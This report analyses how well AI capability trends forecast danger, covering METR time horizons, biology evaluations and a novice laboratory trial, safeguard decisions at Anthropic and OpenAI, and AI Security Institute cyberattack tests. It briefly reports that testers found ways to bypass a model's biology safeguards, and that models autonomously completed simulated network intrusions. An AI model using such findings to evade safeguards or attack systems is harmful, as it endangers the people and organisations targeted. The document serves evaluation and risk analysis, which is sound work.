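The fitted rule can also fail when a developer changes how it trains models. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of the same model that differed only in their training data. The two versions began to score above chance at different losses, even when loss was measured on the same sample text. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training after pretraining can also shift scores substantially with no change in pretraining compute. This happened between GPT-4o and o3.

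A company can partly deal with this by refitting its rule on new small models whenever it changes its training methods, since the small models may take well under 1% of the compute of the large one. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't know what the company has changed. Some instead extrapolate the scores of released models by release date, which doesn't require knowing the training recipe.

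## Extrapolating the length of tasks that AI agents complete

The best-known trend of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs to do the task, then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project have called the test behind the graph "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." Planners can also picture hours of work more easily than a score of 70% on an exam.

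### From timed tasks to a single number

METR first has people with relevant expertise do a set of software tasks, and times them. It then runs each model about eight times on every task, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, and fits an S-shaped curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. The curve can be written as

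p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, figures that the forum user tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that s is about 0.8, which gives the rest of the curve:

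| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

A model with a two-hour horizon still fails at some five-minute tasks and completes some that take a day. How reliable the model must be depends on the user. An attacker who can retry without consequences may accept a 26% chance of completing a day-long task, while a company that wants to leave a model unsupervised needs a success rate far above 80%.

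### How the doubling time changes the notice

In March 2025, METR estimated the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at about 50 minutes. It found that the best models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and warned that the trend might have sped up in 2024. That August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days, or about four and a half months, for 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months by November 2026. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

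A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold. Extrapolating 20 months from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 gives about 7 hours (2^(20/7)) on the slower trend and about 47 hours (2^(20/3.6)) on the faster one.

Now suppose that officials want a safeguard in place before any model reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and that the safeguard takes 18 months to set up. (The 160 hours is an invented limit.)

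| | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in November 2026 | 7 hours | 47 hours |
| Horizon reaches 160 hours | Mid-2029 | May 2027 |
| Latest date to start on the safeguard | End of 2027 | November 2025 |

In December 2026, officials who trusted the seven-month trend would think they had another year before they needed to start, but on the faster trend they would already be a year late. The two columns assume the same danger and differ only in the slope of a line fitted to a small number of models.

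The 27 hours that METR measured lies between the two extrapolations, but it doesn't show which one was better, because METR changed the tasks in the meantime, and tasks that take people equally long can differ in how hard they are for a model. Calculating a doubling time from just the first and last figures gives about 4.2 months, but that result reflects both real progress and the change in tasks.

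Other data confirm that progress sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than in the two years before, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. The index combines many benchmarks, so a quirk in METR's tasks can't fully explain the speedup.

Nobody can tell yet whether the doubling time has settled at a new value or is still shrinking. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to part of the data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump between them, did best overall, but several curves that keep accelerating did nearly as well on individual measures.

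The shape of the curve hardly matters for short forecasts. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, three doublings take 9.8 months, compared with 10.8 if the doubling time stays constant. Ten doublings take 23 months instead of 36, so the shape matters to anyone planning several years ahead.

### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to locate the 50% point, and by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that models failed. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less (METR, 2026). In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

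The new tasks did not stay hard for long. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Mythos Preview then had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the limit of the test, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that are unreliable with the current tasks.

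The top of Mythos Preview's interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. Even a forecaster who knew that horizons double every 3.6 months would have an uncertainty of almost ten months about when models pass a given task length. Mythos Preview's interval also lies entirely inside Opus 4.6's, so the horizons alone are weak evidence that the newer model was better.

METR could narrow the intervals with more long tasks, but these take a lot of skilled work to prepare. Timing three people on each of 30 one-hour tasks takes 90 hours. For 40-hour tasks it takes 3,600 hours, about two years of one person's time, not counting task design or failed attempts. Cotra notes that the times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. New tasks are also useful only briefly. If a new set contains tasks up to four times as long as the current horizon, models catch up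 with the longest ones after two doublings, or about seven months at the recent pace.

With so few informative tasks, the choice of analysis affects the results. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) questions METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans. METR averages only the successful attempts, and counting the failed ones raises horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3.

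The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, which is reassuring because forecasts depend most on the slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it shifts a forecast by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias that would affect the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, and the latest models' horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

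The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty barely rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This easy range may explain some of the growth in time horizons before 2025, but it can't explain the growth since then, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes.

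Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that the idea of a time horizon may break down for tasks that take people weeks. Teams routinely divide a month's project into parts, which they can't usefully do with an hour's debugging. If an AI agent could reliably do 80-hour tasks, copies of it might complete much larger projects by dividing them up. She thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, but that it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. A colleague of hers has proposed measuring how long a large team needs instead. If Cotra is even partly right, the 160-hour limit in the example above would be a poor trigger, because agents could become able to complete much longer projects before their measured horizon reached 160 hours.

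### What forecasters expected and what happened

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made predictions about AI agents for specific dates. Companies had mostly stopped disclosing training compute, so the team started from release dates. They used a straight line to predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then an S-curve to predict its test score from that rating. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On older data, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the score directly from the date. Some of those checks covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

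| Test | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best known setup | Date of a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (security exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | No forecast | Expert level, 1.0, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

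The dates for the first two tests assume the best known elicitation setup. Better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 33% with the team's simple setup to 62% with the best public one.

In August 2025 the forum user Aaron Staley, in a comment on tdo's page, put the best SWE-bench score at 75%. This was far above the 54% forecast, which was for a simple setup rather than the best score. For the 87% forecast to come true, the failure rate had to fall from 25% to 13% in the remaining five months. Pimpale and colleagues had expected their forecasts to underestimate progress, because their method ignored the gains from reasoning models.

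For planners, the intervals matter at least as much as the central estimates. The interval for RE-Bench spans almost eight years. That width probably reflects what the data supported, but it is compatible with either starting work on a safeguard immediately or leaving it to the next government.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

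| Who predicted | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems) by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | $90 billion in combined annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
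| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd predicted faster progress than most on both benchmarks, but his forecasts were still far too slow. He thinks one reason is that nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a steadily rising trend, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a score near zero can be close to rising quickly.

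All these predictions cover the same short period, so many of the errors have the same cause, which is that the faster trend unexpectedly continued. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The errors therefore don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI.

The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overestimated progress on two measures of capability and underestimated revenue. It predicted a SWE-bench score of 85% by the end of August 2025, ten points above Staley's figure. Another commenter on tdo's page read its trend line as giving an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, but models did not pass three hours until April 2026. The scenario also predicted that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd reports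 that events overall have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts.

Cotra's own forecast shows the risk of overcorrecting. In January 2026 she predicted that the leading time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with the middle 60% of her probability between 15 and 40 hours. Less than two months later, she called this much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. She revised it partly because of the result for Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and partly because agents had written whole programs such as a web browser. METR's figure in November was up to 27 hours. The new tasks make the comparison inexact, but the January forecast looks close and the revised one looks about four times too high.

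### Software tasks and dangerous skills

The length of software tasks that a model can complete may be a poor guide to biological weapons risk. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so horizons could grow quickly in software while a hazardous skill improved slowly or not at all.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from other benchmarks. Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more for science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, and doubled every two to six months. On tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

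This is decent evidence that fast growth is not limited to software, although none of these domains is a hazardous skill. But a warning also needs a date. If a skill's time horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter than software's and doubles every four months, the skill is 21 to 27 months behind. A planner who doesn't know the size of the gap could be wrong by two years even if the growth rates are identical.

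The November update included some tasks that a computer can't score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

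Naam (2026) objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even within software, the horizons bear little relation to real work. He estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 from Epoch AI's capability index and compares it with data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

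Part of that gap comes from his estimate. METR's own figure two months later was about the same, 27 hours, but for 50% success, an easier standard. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one, as it was for GPT-5, it would be around 5 hours, and the gap to OpenAI's figure would still be very large, about 25-fold. Real requests are often vague, and some may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. AI with long horizons on tidy tasks can also be useful in practice. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that AI was speeding up research at the company.

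The objection is weakest for cyberattacks, which consist largely of software tasks, often with a clear sign of success. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that reached the top of METR's scale, was also the first to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small simulated company network. Biological work is much less like the tasks METR times, because much of it happens at a laboratory bench.

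## Biological weapons: from written tests to laboratory trials

To assess whether AI could help people make biological weapons, researchers first used written tests of laboratory knowledge, which are quick and cheap. Later they had novices work in a real laboratory and measured whether AI helped them. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide on safeguards in mid-2025, when they had written tests and expert opinion but no large laboratory trial.

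### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known written test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about laboratory methods and why experiments fail. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require an image, and experts scored 21.1% on the other 107.

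Troubleshooting is a sensible thing to test because experiments often go wrong, and a beginner usually needs a supervisor to work out why. A model that could do this would remove one obstacle for an attacker working alone. The low expert score also leaves plenty of room to measure models that outperform experts.

The test is still an early and fairly weak signal. *Beam Model Technical Report* cautions that it measures knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The questions are also phrased as an expert would ask them, but a novice whose experiment has failed may not know what to ask.

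Models passed the human average on a similar test well before any company treated them as dangerous. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, on which people averaged 40%. Every model OpenAI compared scored higher, including GPT-4o, released in 2024. OpenAI did not classify any model as highly capable in biology until July 2025.

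### What experts thought a high score would mean

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. They then revised the estimate on the assumption that AI had gained particular abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

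| Assumption | Annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio checked, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, so the forecast was at least five years too late.

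There are reasons to doubt the survey's literal implication that the annual risk was now five times the experts' baseline. The median expert assigned a slightly lower risk to an AI that let half of non-experts make influenza than to one that did well on a virology exam, even though the first would be much more direct evidence of danger. The difference may just be noise. The experts may also have assumed that an AI this good at virology would be much more capable in other ways, which turned out to be only partly true of o3.

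A later survey by the same institute gives another reason for doubt. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people about the risk of a similar outbreak in 2028. The o3 result was public by then, but their median estimate was again 0.3%. The respondents were not necessarily the same people, and some may not have known about o3. Even so, if experts believed that a top VCT score meant a risk of 1.5%, the median should have been higher. People seem to find a capability less alarming once it exists than when they imagine it, either because they have become complacent or because they can see what the model still can't do.

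### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic's first specific warning came when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It judged the model to be safely below its threshold, which was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected that one of its next models might reach the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company decided to prepare stronger protections for its next top model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, because it wanted to have them ready in time and to start finding their faults.

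Claude Opus 4, released that May, did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of these tasks. Several outside testers also told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested. Anthropic still had not determined whether Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Its policy requires the stronger protections unless the company has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 didn't need them.

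The report adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a careful second test to confirm an early alarm, because the test takes longest when there is least time to run it. Anthropic had about three months between the two releases and met the deadline partly because it had already done the research behind its filters.

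OpenAI took a similar step on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. It treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. For biology, OpenAI defines this as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but reasoned that earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together cross it.

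The test results show why OpenAI found the decision difficult:

| Test | Human score | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% on average | Above the average, but no better than earlier models |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Below both, though better than earlier models |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80th-percentile PhD scientist 63%, expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
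| Ten very hard biology questions | Not reported | 4 correct, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3 |

The big gain in the last row is weak evidence of a general improvement, because SecureBio picked questions that o3 usually got wrong and that depended on searching the literature, which ChatGPT agent was built to do. On 15 VCT questions that o3 usually failed, ChatGPT agent failed too.

OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts spend three to five hours each with a version of the model that would not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but that beginners would still need practical skill and judgment. The model made mistakes that could set back a semi-experienced person by months. The experts were most worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

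Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that releasing the model without these safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible," according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a biosecurity nonprofit, praised the company for acting without definitive evidence. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it applied the classification to GPT-5.

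### What the precautions cost

Anthropic's main safeguard was a set of separate language models that read requests and answers and blocked material useful for biological weapons. Anthropic reports that these models needed only a "moderate" amount of extra computing. It also put in place over 100 security controls against theft of the model, such as limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse dangerous requests and had experts review suspicious ones. Transformer adds that every prompt about biology went through extra checks. Before release, the UK AI Security Institute found seven general ways to bypass the safeguards, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses.

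Both companies could still release their products, so the burden fell mostly on people with harmless questions. Attackers are so rare that even a good filter mostly stops other people. If one biology user in a million is planning an attack, a filter that catches 99% of attackers and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else would stop about 10,000 harmless users for each attacker it catches.

The downside became more visible in 2026, when Anthropic put stricter filters on a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, and sent requests that triggered them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests and were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that also covers other subjects, such as cybersecurity. Two months later, Anthropic changed the biology filters and cut diverted requests by about 85% in its tests, according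 to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what their medical test results meant. If Anthropic was right that it could safely let those requests through, most of the earlier diversions had been unnecessary.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) provides strong evidence about novices. In the trial it describes, 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the kinds of skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Most participants were undergraduates, and about four-fifths studied science or engineering.

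Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The organizers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat each task as often as they liked. After everyone had taken a four-hour course in using AI, the AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

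The three core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from. The team had registered its main outcome in advance, so it couldn't switch to a more striking one afterwards. This matters because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, although funders had no control over the design.

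| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, counting only regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%. There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have given it the higher success rate.

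The secondary results mostly favored AI. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached each of 21 of the 22 steps in the tasks. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the analysis doesn't rule out that AI had no effect. It is also less trustworthy than the main result because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

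The laboratory trial produced findings that written tests could not have. AI helped most where people needed step-by-step instructions. It helped less with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though checking whether cells look healthy is an obvious reason to upload one. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

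Hardly anyone had predicted the result. Parry and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast how many participants would finish all three core tasks:

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. The groups were small, though, so their ranking by accuracy could be partly due to chance.

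AI thus matched top virologists on written tests more than five years earlier than experts had expected, but it helped novices in the laboratory less than they had forecast.

### Was the early alarm false?

The trial tested Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic had activated its stronger protections. The model ran without filters, and the participants were similar to the people described in the company's threshold. The organizers also made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and letting participants do the tasks separately. If AI still didn't help more people finish, the simplest conclusion is that Opus 4 was below the threshold and the warning was a false alarm.

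However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. The team calculates that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing (from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

Readers can use these figures to estimate roughly how much the result should change their minds. Suppose a reader thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to triple the odds or to have no effect. A trial of this kind fails to find an effect 27% of the time if AI triples the odds, and at least 95% of the time if it has no effect. After a null result, the probability that AI tripled the odds falls from 50% to about 22%. If the reader had instead thought doubling and no effect were equally likely, the probability of doubling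 would fall only to about 40%. The AI group did slightly worse, so the actual result should lower these probabilities somewhat further, but it is still much stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

Making the tasks easier could also have hidden some of the benefit. A real attempt includes finding equipment, which OpenAI's experts thought ChatGPT agent was good at helping with. An attacker might have more than eight weeks, or be better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

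The models also went out of date quickly. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out six months later. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. By December 2026, the models participants used most of the time were more than a year and a half old, and the trial offers little reassurance about their successors.

For the models of mid-2025, the false-alarm reading is probably closer to the truth, at least for novices attempting the whole sequence. But the companies' warnings can't be strictly scored, because neither company predicted that its model would prove dangerous or set a date by which the danger should appear. They said only that they couldn't rule it out. The trial made a very large benefit unlikely, but it didn't rule out a moderate one.

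Most forecasters changed their minds only slightly. When Parry and colleagues told them the result, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They would put the risk at 0.7% if a future trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, but they did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those forecasts could easily be too low, because an earlier panel badly underestimated AI on the VCT.

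### The thresholds in late 2026

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treats its small, fast model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as having reached CB-1 (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025 only the company's best model had stronger protections, and 17 months later it applied them to its smallest new one. It used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's biology capabilities, because that model is well behind the leading ones. The CB-1 classifications are still precautionary, since no published trial has shown that a novice with one of these models can make a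 weapon. Opus 5.5 also has broader safeguards, which restrict some legitimate biology research even though Anthropic judges the model to be below CB-2.

Anthropic has become less certain that its models fall below the higher threshold, CB-2. In June 2026, it concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with some uncertainty (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), and about Mythos 5.2 in November. The public can use Mythos 5.2 only as Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, but organizations doing biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

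The definition of the threshold changed in August 2026. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definition covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He considers that a reasonable main scenario but worries about ignoring the others. He also expects that a company would rewrite its threshold if a model technically crossed it in a way that seemed harmless.

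In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but doubts that tests like Anthropic's would catch a step change in advance. The doubt is reasonable, because evaluators test a model only after it has been trained. They also have less to compare it with than they did for the lower threshold. Hong and colleagues could use a harmless virus as a stand-in for a known dangerous one, but nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a new weapon would work.

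Anthropic judges its smaller models to be below CB-2 partly because they struggle with long, open-ended research. If models' ability to sustain long research in biology improved at close to the rate of their time horizons on software tasks, this limitation could disappear from one model to the next.

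## Cyberattack tests in 2026 and how much notice they gave

Evaluators can test for cyberattacks more directly than for biological weapons by letting a model attack a simulated company network and seeing whether it gets in. A run takes hours or days. A model first completed one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks in April 2026. By November, two models could complete a much harder one every time.

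### The trend before April 2026

The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks in 2024, and that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025.

The AI Security Institute also calculates an 80% time horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the Institute had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The new estimate looked robust, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, and METR's software tasks gave a similar 4.2 months.

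Even the faster trend led to a forecast that was much too low. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview just over six months later. By then, the horizon would have reached about 28 minutes if it had doubled every eight months, or about 40 minutes if it had doubled every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that the Institute estimated at eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks is a small sample, and the Institute had timed few people on them, but its time estimates would have to be at least 12 times too long for the 40-minute forecast to be right.

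The horizon also understates what an attacker could do, because the Institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them over time. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that the Institute can't calculate a horizon. Outsiders also had less warning than the Institute, because it didn't publish its February estimate until May, after Mythos Preview had overtaken it.

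### From half an attack to a whole one

Mythos Preview's best-known cyber result came from The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the Institute estimates it would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Until then, the count of complete attacks had been zero for every model, but the Institute also counted the steps each model completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

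A forecaster could have learned quite a lot from Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at the first failure, that average implies a success rate of about 95% per step and a 21% chance of finishing. A model with that chance would still fail ten runs in a row about one time in 11, so Opus 4.6 could have been close to finishing even though it completed no runs. The assumption is crude, since one very hard step can stop nearly every run. For Mythos Preview, it implies that 46% of runs would finish, compared with the actual 30%, though the difference could be chance.

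Even a perfect reading of the step counts would have given only about two months' notice, because Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5 and announced Mythos Preview on April 7.

The Institute then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second network that the first version had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A company or regulator that tests a model only once could miss a change like this.

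Neither network had anyone defending it. The models already had access to the network when they started, and they were not penalized for setting off security alerts. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute expected tests on undefended networks to become too easy to tell the best models apart, and began building harder tests.

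### The claim of eight months of progress in two

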